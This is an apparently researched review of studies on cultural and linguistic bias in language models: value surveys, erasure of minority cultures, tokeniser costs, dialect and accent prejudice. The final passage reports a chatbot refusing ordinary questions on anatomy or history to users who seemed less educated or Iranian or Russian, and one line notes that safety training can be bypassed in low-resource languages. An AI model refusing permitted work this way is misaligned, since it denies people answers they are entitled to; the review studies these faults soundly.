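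Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 chose the option in the same position up to 92% of the time. Asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the results cancels out much of this bias, whereas repeating the question in the same order would only reproduce it.

Repeating questions is still useful because a model's answers can vary. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten commercial models each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%, so a single answer from DeepSeek would often be misleading. The study used the European Social Survey because the World Values Survey's questions and results were probably in the models' training data, and the models might reproduce them.

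A country with middling opinions can also look well represented by accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries bunched near the middle of nearly every scale. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) measured this on 150 scenarios, with a replication that had a preregistered main prediction. The models' estimates typically put societies only about half as far apart as people's survey answers did.

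None of these designs solves the problem that a model's questionnaire answers may not match its behaviour. Didenko and colleagues report that in one earlier test, the values models expressed in a questionnaire had almost no correlation (0.04) with those in their free-text replies to situations. An audit of survey answers can therefore be reliable and still poorly predict the advice a user will get.

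### What a national average hides

Nearly all these audits use a country to stand for a culture, so a model can match a country and miss every minority in it. Suppose that 95% of a country's people give the importance of God an average of 8 and a minority of 5% gives it an average of 2. The national average is

0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 2 = 7.7

Suppose 95% of a country belongs to a majority that averages 8 on a question scored from 1 to 10, and the other 5% belongs to a minority that averages 2. A model that averages 7.7 matches the national average exactly, but it is 0.3 points from the majority and 5.7 from the minority. Comparing whole distributions can also hide the minority's omission. If everyone in the majority answered 8 and everyone in the minority answered 2, a model that always answered 8 would have a normalized Wasserstein distance of 0.05 × 6 / 9, or about 0.03. That result would look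 excellent even though the model left the minority out completely.

The survey data itself contains little about small groups. A random sample of 2,000 Indians would include about three Meitei. The World Values Survey requires its questionnaire to be translated only into languages spoken by at least 15% of a country's population, so surveyors in Spain need not offer it in Basque. People who speak only a smaller language could therefore be missing from the survey data used to audit models as well as from the training data.

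Dividing the sample into smaller groups makes the results less certain. Czolgowski and Iyasele required at least ten respondents for each kind of person they described. For the smallest groups, the margin of uncertainty around the distance was about 0.30 wide, more than twice the difference between Bielik's best and worst countries. They also divided people by sex, age and education but not by ethnicity or language, so even their detailed profiles contain no minority cultures.

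The best evidence on differences within countries comes from Wightman and colleagues, who compared their ten models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For each person and question, they calculated

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

and averaged the results. The models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated and from more western parts of Europe. Religion and occupation also made a difference. A person's country explained about as much of the variation in agreement as 15 social characteristics put together, and the two combined explained considerably more than either alone. Country is therefore a useful proxy, but an audit that stops there misses a lot.

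Social scientists disagree about how much country-level comparisons miss. Wightman and colleagues cite researchers who hold that values vary much more within countries than between them, and others who defend nations as strong cultural units. They also cite a warning that the World Values Survey's value scales may not be comparable outside wealthy democracies. If people in two countries understand a question differently, a model's distance from one country doesn't measure the same thing as its distance from the other.

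Some newer audits examine variation within countries. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) groups its comparisons by country and interview language, and its Canadian group is French-speaking. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) compares agreement among people in a country with agreement among models answering for that country. Greater agreement among the models would suggest that they exaggerate the consensus, which can easily hide a minority's dissent.

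### Whether a model should match the majority

Tao and colleagues found that models lean towards values that include gender equality and tolerance of foreigners and sexual minorities. Calling a model's distance from a national average "bias" suggests that the model should match that average, but many people would not want a developer to correct this lean.

Whether the distance is a fault depends partly on the task. If someone asks what Jordanians think about divorce, an answer that fits Finland is wrong. When a model writes an email for a user, it should express the user's views. Tao and colleagues warn that people could unintentionally convey more support for gender equality than they feel, but a model that matched their country's average could misrepresent them just as badly.

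Alignment is harder to judge when a model gives advice. In the dilemma about the wife's career, the woman asking for help says she doesn't want to give it up. A reply that supports her will probably score as individualist, while one that sides with her husband would be closer to a conservative national average. The audit would count the second reply as better aligned, although it opposes what she wants. Even an accurate survey result would show only what most people believe, and it takes a further argument to show that she should follow them.

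Matching the majority can be worse still for minorities. The World Values Survey asks people whom they would not like as neighbours, and the list includes people of a different race or religion and people who speak a different language. If 60% of a country's respondents rejected neighbours who speak another language, a model that did so in 60% of its answers would get a perfect score for cultural alignment while reproducing the majority's hostility to minority cultures.

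Defenders of local norms can reply that a model's default is not neutral either. A company in California has no obvious authority to decide how a Nigerian family should weigh duty against ambition, and an eldest child may see caring for her parents as what she most wants to do. A model that treats such duties as outside pressure misunderstands her, whatever the national average is. Someone can believe that women's equality is a universal value and still accept this point and want the model to understand the other view and describe it fairly.

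A model's liberal lean doesn't reliably favour minorities. Members of a devout community in a secular country may find its advice close to the majority's opinions and far from their own. An audit based on national averages would record the model's advice as a good match for the country.

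## What model outputs erase or flatten

To find the cultures that models leave out, researchers have to read what the models write about places, families and ceremonies, and check what the models remove from people's own writing. A survey of a model's opinions can't reveal a culture that never comes up in its answers.

### Omission and simplification

Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, took the idea of cultural erasure from media studies and split it into omission, where a culture doesn't appear at all, and simplification, where it appears only in a one-dimensional form. For example, a model omits Meitei weddings if it never mentions them unless someone asks, and simplifies them if it reduces every one to drums, silk and timeless tradition.

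To measure omission, the researchers asked PaLM 2, an old Google model, for travel advice. They used seven requests, such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?", in four settings, and collected ten answers for each combination, 280 in all. A region's score was the share of answers that named a city there. Southern Europe scored 49%, Southern Asia 9% and Northern Africa 3%. Eight of the 22 regions scored zero, including Western, Central and Eastern Africa. Northern Europe scored 28%, but London was the only city named there, so the regional score hid the omission of all the others.

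To study simplification, the team had PaLM, an even older model, write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities. Three raters marked the themes in each description, and a theme counted if at least two raters marked it. Nine of the ten cities with the lowest scores for culture were in Africa or Asia, as were seven of the ten with the highest scores for the economy. But this contrast is between continents, and descriptions of African cities mentioned culture (21%) about as often as the economy (20%). The raters, all recruited in India, may also have missed details about cities they didn't know.

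Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that nobody can identify erasure without some idea of what a better answer would contain. Qadri and colleagues never state theirs. Liu and colleagues infer that it is an equal amount of cultural information about every country. They ask auditors to spell out six things, which an audit of Meitei weddings might fill in like this:

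| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Target: who or what is missing | Meitei wedding customs |
| Object of analysis: where to look | A thousand answers to "Describe a wedding in Manipur" |
| Background conditions: the pattern worth avoiding | Prejudice against north-eastern peoples in India |
| Base knowledge: what the answer should draw on | Published accounts, including those in Meitei |
| Alternative: a better set of answers | Meitei weddings appear about as often as they take place there |
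| De-emphasis: how the real answers fall short | Weddings from elsewhere in India appear instead |

The fifth row involves a value judgement. An earlier study compared how often a model completed "I am from" with each country's name to that country's share of English speakers. Liu and colleagues criticise the study for not explaining why the two should match.

### Caste and religion in stories about India

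In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) used the Indian census as their standard. They generated 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Half of the prompts asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. The researchers sorted the castes into the government's legal categories. "General Castes" are the groups outside the categories that qualify for affirmative action, and they include most of the socially dominant castes.

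When the prompt only asked for a story, General Castes were heavily over-represented. Their share of birth stories exceeded their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus were over-represented in all four states and for all three events, while Muslims, who make up 14% of Indians, were nearly absent.

The team also showed the model its previous stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. This changed the castes in the stories, but not reliably. In Rajasthan and Odisha, some prompts pushed General Castes below their real share, while in Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu General Castes usually remained overrepresented. The Hindu majority in the stories barely shrank outside Odisha.

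Asking for variety reduced omission but led to simplification. In Odisha, 22% of people belong to officially listed tribes, many of which regard themselves as Indigenous, yet many of the new Odisha stories described a "tribal" ritual without naming a tribe. These stories also had the highest rate of invented caste names, at 18.2%, compared with 2.4% for Uttar Pradesh.

Marriages between caste groups were much more common in the stories than in real life. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model may in effect choose the bride's caste and the groom's caste separately. If group *i* has a share *pᵢ*, the expected share of mixed marriages is then

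Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If a model chose partners without regard to group, then with invented population shares of 30%, 50% and 20%, 62% of couples would be mixed (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.62), in a country where many families still oppose such marriages. A model could therefore match each group's share in the census exactly and still misrepresent how the groups live together.

Seth and colleagues think the model exaggerated whatever lead the majority had in its training data, as sampling and preference training can do. But they couldn't inspect that data, and a group's share of the text may differ greatly from its share of the population.

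### Stereotypes of minorities in India and Nepal

Models can also judge a group negatively even when it appears often. *FairI Tales* (2025) tested models' judgements about people from different Indian castes, regions, tribes and religions. The models tended to judge Brahmins positively and Dalits and Chamars, who are near the bottom of the caste hierarchy, negatively. They also judged tribal identities negatively, along with north-eastern identities, a category that includes the Meitei. Among religions, however, small groups such as Jains and Buddhists did better than the major ones.

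Pandey and Chhetri (2026) carried out a similar audit for Nepal, which has more than 125 caste and ethnic groups. They wrote over 2,400 pairs of English sentences, each with a stereotype and a sentence that contradicts it. One pair is about the Tharu, an Indigenous people of Nepal's southern plains. The stereotype is that Tharu men are naturally good at farming but not at studying, and the contradicting sentence is that many of them excel academically.

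Seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, rated their agreement with each sentence and also completed open-ended prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, bias in the ratings averaged between 0.36 and 0.43, depending on the sampling settings. The bias rate in the completions was about 0.75. For race and ethnicity, the models showed the least bias when rating sentences but some of the most when completing prompts. An audit that only measures whether a model agrees with prejudiced statements could therefore miss much of its bias.

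Both audits examine how models treat a group once someone has named it, and neither measures omission. Pandey and Chhetri tested only English, so their results provide little evidence about the output Nepalis get in Nepali or Tharu.

### When different traditions produce similar stories

In August 2026, Rathore tested whether models blend India's storytelling traditions into one. Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote 54 short texts based on the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. Rathore converted these texts and authentic ones into embeddings, where a cosine similarity near 1 between two texts means they closely resemble each other.

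For both models and all three traditions, the texts resembled their own tradition (similarity scores of 0.55 to 0.66) more than the other two (0.41 to 0.56). But a model's average text for one tradition also resembled its average text for another (0.52 to 0.66), which Rathore takes as a sign of partial homogenisation.

That conclusion is shaky because the study doesn't report how similar the authentic traditions are to one another on the same scale. Averaging also tends to raise similarity because it smooths out what is peculiar to each text. The study shows more clearly that the models distinguished the traditions, at least when the prompt named them.

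Flattening may be more visible in the plots. Rathore cites a study by Rettberg and Wigers in which GPT-4o mini wrote 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same outline, in which someone settles a small community conflict by reconnecting with tradition. A story could describe a Meitei festival accurately in every detail and still have the same plot as the model's stories about other cultures.

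### Minority languages in China

*Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2025) compared six Chinese and four Western open models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on up to 21 language varieties. The Chinese models were better at Mandarin, the language of China's dominant group, but had no general advantage in the country's other languages. Chinese and Western models had almost the same strengths and weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.93. The Chinese models handled French and German well, yet sometimes couldn't identify Kazakh or Uyghur.

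Wang and colleagues think the likely reason is that developers everywhere use similar data and compete on the same, mostly English tests. Larger models may do better, but the study shows how a national model can repeat the global pattern. It served the country's largest language but did about as little for its minorities as foreign models had.

The newest audit, *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, November 2026), tested 14 models on cultural knowledge as well as language, using 24,663 questions in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. On the knowledge tasks, which include history, folklore and traditional medicine, Gemini 3 Flash scored 67 in Tibetan, 66 in Uyghur and 48 in Mongolian. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53 in Tibetan and 32 in Mongolian. Less than two years earlier, *TLUE* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had found that most models did worse than random guessing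 on a different Tibetan test.

The new test is also skewed towards Chinese material. Only 32% of its questions come from materials about the minorities or from their official language exams, while 57% are translations of Chinese tests. The translated questions include those on safety and values, so a model can score well in Uyghur by meeting standards written for Chinese. The test might also favour Gemini, because a Gemini model drafted the cultural questions, although human experts revised them.

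Translation has caused similar problems elsewhere. According to an analysis cited by Biderman and colleagues, 28% of the questions in Global MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, required culturally sensitive knowledge. A developer who tunes a model to translated tests may mainly teach it the culture of the tests' original writers in more languages.

Li and colleagues left Zhuang, the language of China's largest minority, out of their audit because good data was hard to find and two of the newest large multilingual corpora contained no Zhuang. The lack of training data therefore also limited what the audit could test.

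### What models remove when they rewrite English

Models can also erase cultural features from text they are asked to edit. An Indian office worker might write "Kindly do the needful and revert back at the earliest." A model asked to make this more professional might return "Please complete the task and respond promptly." The revision keeps the request but loses the conventional Indian phrasing and much of its deference.

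Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, had five small open models rewrite 1,490 emails, posts and articles in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English. With three different instructions, this produced 22,350 rewrites. The researchers then searched for 108 expressions typical of the three non-American varieties. When the instruction was to make the text more professional and grammatically correct, the losses were:

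| Type of marker | Example | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" becomes "Hello" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" becomes "Discuss" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "Revert back" becomes "Respond" | 37.1% |
| All markers | | 53.1% |

The study's headline figure is much lower, an average loss of 10% per text. The most likely explanation is that this average includes texts without markers. The collection contained 624 markers in 1,490 texts, so at least 866 texts had none, although the paper says the researchers chose only texts with at least one. The 53% figure is therefore the better guide to what happens to a marker.

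The user asked for some of these changes, and many Indian editors would also correct "discuss about" in a formal letter. The loss of politeness is harder to defend as a correction, because "Respected sir" is grammatically correct. Asking the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice reduced the average loss by 29% compared with the first instruction, and the rewrites stayed just as close to the original meaning. Some of them, though, kept "kindly" only as a general courtesy and lost the respect it shows to a superior.

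### An experiment with Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

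| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a program that guesses the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for the emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who wrote about an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |
| Indians who wrote about Christmas | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The rise in similarity is 0.44 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. To find out whose style had changed, the researchers compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who had none. The suggestions brought Indians closer to Americans' usual style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans closer to Indians' by 0.12. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the shift, since errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

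These results are less certain than they look. Agarwal and colleagues compared every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic, then treated these thousands of overlapping pairs as independent in their statistical test. The last two rows of the table come from so few people that chance could easily explain them.

The essays also converged partly because GPT-4o supplied about 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans', and essays that share a source tend to sound alike. The effect on the writers is still real. GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. One participant without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which could equally describe Christmas.

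### From outputs back to training data

Agarwal and colleagues warn that this could become a loop. If people publish writing that models have made more Western, later models will learn from it and make even more Western suggestions. Some links in that chain have better support than others:

| Link | Basis |
|---|---|
| Models favour dominant cultures when they write | Observed in several audits |
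| Suggestions make people's writing more alike | Observed in the experiment above |
| People publish the altered text and crawlers collect it | Inferred, since the experiment ended with the essays |
| Quality filters keep it | Likely for filters like Olmo 3's, which reward a resemblance to chatbot conversations |
| The next model omits more as a result | Inferred |

A simple calculation suggests how strong the loop might be. Suppose that 3% of the wedding descriptions people write come from a minority culture, that models write 30% of all new descriptions, and that at a temperature of 0.5 a model reduces a 3% share to 0.1%. The minority's share of new text is then

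0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 0.1% ≈ 2.1%

If a second model learns only from this new text, the share barely falls further, because people still write most of the descriptions and their habits haven't changed. The loop would do more damage if models wrote most of the text, or if their suggestions changed what people wrote about. In the second case, the 3% itself would fall, which is why the experiment with Indian writers matters despite its size.

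### Is a generic answer better than a stereotyped one?

One could argue that generic answers do less harm than inaccurate or stereotyped ones. A story that mentions only "a festive meal" can't name the wrong dish, and an answer that doesn't describe a Meitei wedding can't get its customs wrong. Stereotypes can also feed prejudice in a way that bland answers don't. When a model has little information about a culture, a vague answer may be the more honest one.

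The defence is weaker when the user has asked about a particular culture, because a vague answer then fails the task. A generic answer may not be neutral either. The "warmth" and gifts in the Diwali essay were harmless, but they took the place of details specific to Diwali. Dhingra treats erasure and stereotyping as related faults, since in both cases a model's output shows less variety than exists among the people it describes.

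In the main study in *TALES*, 108 annotators from 71 places in India checked 540 stories by six models and found problems in 88% of them. That figure includes spelling mistakes and lapses of logic as well as cultural errors. The number of problems in a story was only weakly correlated (−0.27) with how relatable readers found it, so a story with few problems could still be hard to relate to.

The models often had the information they needed to avoid these errors. When the researchers turned the errors into separate questions, the models answered 77% of the English ones correctly. A model may therefore correctly answer that only the bride and groom wear a certain ornament and still put it on a guest.

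### Scoring both faults

An audit that counts only errors rewards a model for saying nothing specific. One that counts only cultural references rewards a model for cramming them in. *TALES* recorded both, along with readers' ratings from 1 to 5:

| Model | Cultural items per story | Items per sentence | Share of items wrong | Relatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 2.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
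| GPT-4.1 | 75.9 | 1.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.5 | 1.1 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| Aya 32B | 69.6 | 1.8 | 11.4% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.0 | 1.8 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 | 2.1 | 8.6% | 3.3 |

Llama made the fewest errors per story, which the researchers attribute to its generic text with few cultural items. But it had as many items per sentence as Gemini, so its stories may just have been shorter. Gemma had the fewest items per sentence. Gemini had the most items overall, the lowest share of errors and the best ratings, which suggests that a model can be both detailed and accurate.

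A story can do well on these two scores and still simplify a culture. A story full of filter coffee and jasmine could have a high count and no factual errors, but one participant from South India called the coffee a stereotype because many people there prefer tea. *TALES* therefore has separate categories for clichés and for oversimplification, such as calling a Bengali *alpana*, a decorative floor painting, by the general Indian term *rangoli*.

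An audit of Meitei weddings could combine these methods. Researchers would first repeatedly ask a model to describe a wedding in Manipur and count how often the wedding was Meitei. They would then ask for Meitei weddings by name and have several Meitei readers mark what was wrong, vague or clichéd. Finally, they would check whether a hundred answers all described nearly the same wedding. Separate scores would be more useful than one total, because a developer couldn't tell from a total whether the model needs to include more about the Meitei or fabricate less.

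## Unequal service and unequal judgement of speakers

A vague description of a Meitei wedding mostly affects how other people see the Meitei. Gaps in training data can also cause an AI system to serve some speakers worse than others. For example, a nurse who asks a question in Amharic may pay more than an English speaker for a less accurate answer. The same gaps can lead to unequal judgement when someone uses an AI system to assess people. A job applicant may get a lower rating because a model treats her Nigerian English as bad English.

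### Test scores by language

An AI system can officially support a language and still be of little use to its speakers. *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages*, a blog post by the think tank Center for Global Development, contrasts Meta's claim to recognise speech in 1,600 languages with failures such as mistranslated medical advice and a false report that an Indian chief minister had died. The post gives no error rates. According to the post, AI poorly represents the languages and local conditions of 4 billion people.

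The November 2026 test of China's minority languages suggests that models are getting better at Tibetan, but it differs too much from the earlier test to show by how much. Progress in Tibetan is also not evidence of progress in the many languages that no test covers. *The Tokenizer Tax* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, reports that frontier models' scores drop by 13 to 24 percentage points on translated test questions, but this is a rough guide at best.

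Lack of text is the obvious explanation for unequal service across languages. Biderman and colleagues note that where developers have described their training data, it is often at least 90% English. They cite experiments in which models trained in the same way learned some languages more easily than others, so equal amounts of text might not produce equal service. They also cite research showing that people could get around safety training by asking in a language with little training data.

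### What a translated test leaves out

Many multilingual scores come from translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in English on subjects ranging from law to medicine. *Global MMLU* (2024) breaks down the 28% of its questions that depend on culturally sensitive knowledge, such as facts about a region or its customs. Of these, 86.5% concern Western culture, and 73.9% of the Western ones require knowledge about the United States. The share of the whole test that depends on knowing something about the United States is then roughly

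0.28 × 0.865 × 0.739 ≈ 0.18

or nearly one question in five. Middle Eastern culture accounts for just 2.7%.

Translating the test into Amharic leaves its subject matter American. A model could in principle get full marks even if it could not answer any questions about Ethiopian law. Another model that processes Amharic well might lose marks on American legal terms that have no usual Amharic equivalent. Reporting the culturally sensitive questions separately would make such scores easier to interpret, but the test would still lack questions about Ethiopia.

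### Why the same answer can cost more

AI companies usually charge developers by the token, and most tokenisers need more tokens for some languages than for others. In the most common method, the software starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, adds that pair to its list as a new token, and repeats this until the list is full. If the sample is mostly English, "wedding" soon becomes a single token. Each character in the Amharic script takes up three bytes, and an Amharic word that is rare in the sample stays split into many tokens.

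*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared the number of tokens per word in 20 African languages and English, using translations of the same sentences. With GPT-5's tokeniser, the median African language had 1.88 times as many as English. Amharic had 7.4 times as many, and Bambara, a language of Mali, had 8.9 times as many when written in the N'Ko script.

Suppose a company charges $10 per million tokens. An English answer of 250 words, at about 1.2 tokens per word, takes 300 tokens and costs 0.3 cents. An Amharic answer with the same number of words would take

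300 × 7.4 = 2,220 tokens

and cost 2.2 cents. A health service that sends 100,000 answers a month would pay $300 in English and $2,220 in Amharic.

This probably overstates the price of Amharic. Somide treats tokens per word as a measure of the tokens needed for the same meaning, but an Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English. If the Amharic answer had only 175 words, it would cost about five times as much as the English one. For a language that needs more words than English, Somide's ratio would understate the cost. Somide also reports almost identical ratios on a second set of texts, with a correlation of 0.9998, but the second set was built from the first, so the agreement adds very little support.

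Extra tokens also slow replies and use more of the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Newer tokenisers have reduced the problem. The average ratio for African languages was 3.31 with GPT-4's tokeniser and 2.38 with Google's Gemma 4 tokeniser, the best Somide tested. Some languages still fare much worse. Marketplace's *The hidden cost of using AI in another language* (2026) cites an analysis by the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research in which the same model cost up to 17 times as much in some places. Vukosi Marivate, who directs an AI institute at the University of Pretoria, told the programme that a shortage of digital text is one cause.

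Changing the tokenizer is another possible remedy, besides adding more text. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett et al., 2025) found that the gap shrinks when the length of the token list is chosen to suit each language, or when a token can extend across the space between two words. Lengthening the list doesn't reduce the gap by itself.

Models also tend to answer less accurately in languages that need more tokens per word, as *The Token Tax* (2025) found for African languages. The tokeniser may not be the cause, because a language with little text online is likely to have both an unsuitable tokeniser and a model that has learned it badly. The same study estimates that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training. That seems too high, because developers normally cut training text into pieces of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens should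 cost about twice as much.

### The same problems in two kinds of English

Comparing two varieties of English makes it easier to separate the tokeniser's effect from the model's. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave eight models the same problems in mathematics, programming, logic and planning, once in standard American English and once in African American Language (AAL). Models from every family did worse in AAL, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a related test on smaller open models, AAL lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points on average, while random typos and the other changes Yang tried lowered it by at most 1.23 points.

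AAL needs only slightly more tokens than standard English, about 0.07 more per word in a collection of tweets. To test whether this small difference mattered, Yang made nine open models process the problems one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four, so the way the tokeniser splits a prompt doesn't seem to cause the gap. The experiment can't show how the models would have performed if they had been trained with a different tokeniser from the start.

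The models were much worse at predicting AAL. Their average loss was 0.56 higher per token, so the correct next token typically got only about 57% of the probability it got in standard English (e^−0.56 ≈ 0.57). One would expect this if the models had seen little AAL in training, and AAL is very scarce in open corpora. But Yang didn't train any models, so the study can't confirm that more AAL text would close the gap.

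A minority variety doesn't always need more tokens. In Yang's comparison, Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer than standard American English. However, a program generated those texts by applying grammatical rules, and real speakers may write differently.

### Accents that software mishears

For speech, researchers usually measure service by the word error rate:

error rate = (wrong words + missed words + added words) / words spoken

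*English Accent Accuracy Analysis in a State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Recognition System* (2021) reported error rates up to 10 percentage points higher for accents far from American and British English, such as Asian ones. The system did best on accents from the United States, Canada, England, Ireland and New Zealand, which were probably the most common in its training recordings. Ireland and New Zealand have small populations, so speakers may also benefit from sounding like people who are well represented in the recordings.

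*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* compared software with human experts. The software's accuracy varied with the speaker's first language, while the human ratings showed no such bias. Two of the study's three data sets had only 12 and 60 speakers, but the result suggests that the differences in accuracy come mainly from the software, not from some accents being harder to understand.

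### Matched-guise testing

Unequal judgement is harder to detect than unequal service because two job applicants usually differ in more than their dialect. Matched-guise testing removes the other differences. The psychologist Wallace Lambert developed it in Montreal around 1960. He recorded bilingual people reading the same passage in English and in French and played the recordings to listeners who thought they were hearing different people. The listeners rated the English versions higher on many traits.

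To test a language model, researchers write the same content in two varieties and ask the same question about each writer, such as which job would suit them. The prompt doesn't mention race or origin. The result is the average difference over n pairs of texts:

gap = (1/n) × Σ (score of standard version − score of dialect version)

The test works only if the two versions mean the same thing. Yang checked this by comparing the embeddings of AAL tweets and their standard rewrites. The similarity was 0.92, against 0.41 for unrelated texts. But swapping some letters in the standard tweets gave a higher similarity, 0.96. The rewrites may therefore have changed the tone or meaning slightly, which could explain a small part of any gap in the ratings.

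### From mock trials to German dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King published the best-known test of this kind in *Nature* in 2024. The models they tested consistently gave speakers of AAL less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, the models also convicted AAL speakers more often and sentenced them to death more often, according to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. No real employer or court took part, and the models are now several generations old.

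Hofmann and colleagues called this prejudice covert because dialect triggered it even in some models that no longer expressed prejudice when a prompt mentioned Black people. A developer who tested only with explicit mentions of race could have concluded that post-training had solved the problem.

Newer models still judge people by dialect. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) describes a study in which every system tested, including GPT-5, rated speakers of German dialects less favourably than speakers of Standard German. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that language models can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes. The prejudice therefore extends to newer models, beyond the United States and beyond race. These findings don't establish that the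 latest models would also sentence speakers of AAL more harshly.

Post-training doesn't reliably correct the problem. Yang tested ten reward models, programs that score answers during post-training, by giving them the same question and answer in standard English and AAL. Eight scored the two varieties differently to a statistically significant degree, but the direction depended on the subject. On average, they scored standard English higher for programming problems and AAL higher for planning, though the effects were small. A company that used such a program to train a chatbot could unknowingly strengthen a prejudice in one subject and weaken it in another.

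### Nigerian newscasts

Agbeleoba's *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting* used matched-guise testing on GPT-4, an old OpenAI model. GPT-4 rated each text's professionalism from 1 to 10 and gave the Nigerian English versions lower scores. It described local features as "informalities" or "errors", although Nigerian English has its own established norms and educated speakers and national broadcasters use it. When asked to rewrite the texts, GPT-4 replaced those features. It was also less confident in assessing the tone of the Nigerian versions and failed to recognise some Nigerian names.

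The study had only four pairs of texts. Even if the Nigerian version scored lower in all four, this would happen by chance one time in 16 if the two versions were equally likely to come out ahead:

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 ≈ 6%

That is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance, so the result is best seen as a reason for a larger study. The result fits the earlier finding that models remove Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian expressions when they make English more "professional".

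### Judging a voice

Some newer models process recordings directly, so a speaker's accent can affect the reply even when the model gets every word right. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much audio models' open-ended answers changed with the speaker's accent. In a second set of recordings, used as a check, the shift was largest when the speaker asked for advice (a score of 8.25) and smallest when the model reviewed a job candidate (1.97). The models ranked similarly in both sets, which makes the pattern more credible, although the second set had only 24 speakers. The scores don't show which accent got the better advice.

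*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found mostly small differences in the quality of replies to six accents. In LFM2-Audio, the average helpfulness rating was 0.59 points higher for the best-served accent, Southern British, than for the worst-served, Eastern European. In Qwen3-Omni, the spread was 0.14. The replies were about equally polite, and 88% of the comparisons for respect were ties. When an AI judge picked the best and worst replies from each group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. A user who gets slightly less helpful advice in a polite tone would have little reason to suspect that her accent played a part.

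Other features of a test can matter more than the speaker. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that nine audio models were highly sensitive to the language and to the order of the answer options, but fairly robust to the speaker's gender. An accent effect found with only one order of options could result from that order.

### Missing data or prejudiced data

A model can treat a group of speakers badly because its training data contains too little of their language, or because the data contains prejudice against them. In the first case the model misunderstands what they say. In the second it may understand them perfectly and still rate them lower. The evidence is not always easy to sort, but some findings fit one explanation better:

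| Finding | Likelier source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription errors for some accents | Missing data | Errors are rarest for accents that are probably common in the training recordings |
| Wrong answers to problems in AAL | Largely missing data | The models predict AAL text badly |
| Nigerian names that GPT-4 didn't recognise | Missing data | Recognising a name takes knowledge of it, not an opinion of the speaker |
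| Less prestigious jobs and more convictions for speakers of AAL | Prejudiced data | The two versions have the same content, and the rating concerns the person |
| Low professionalism scores for Nigerian English | Prejudiced data, post-training or both | The texts and the human raters may both have favoured standard English |

With the AAL problems, unfamiliar text seems to be only part of the explanation, because typos that made the models about equally uncertain did less damage. The models may have misread the dialect's grammar. "He be working" means that he usually works, but a model with little experience of AAL could take it to mean that he is working now. The models may also have learned to associate AAL with poorer answers and imitated those answers. Yang's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

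Poor service doesn't always come from gaps in the training text. MIT News describes a study in which a chatbot refused to answer questions on subjects such as anatomy, nuclear power and history when the user appeared to be a less educated person from Iran or Russia. It answered the same questions correctly for other users, so it had the information. The researchers suspect that alignment training may lead models to withhold answers from people they might misinform, a problem that adding Persian or Russian text wouldn't correct.

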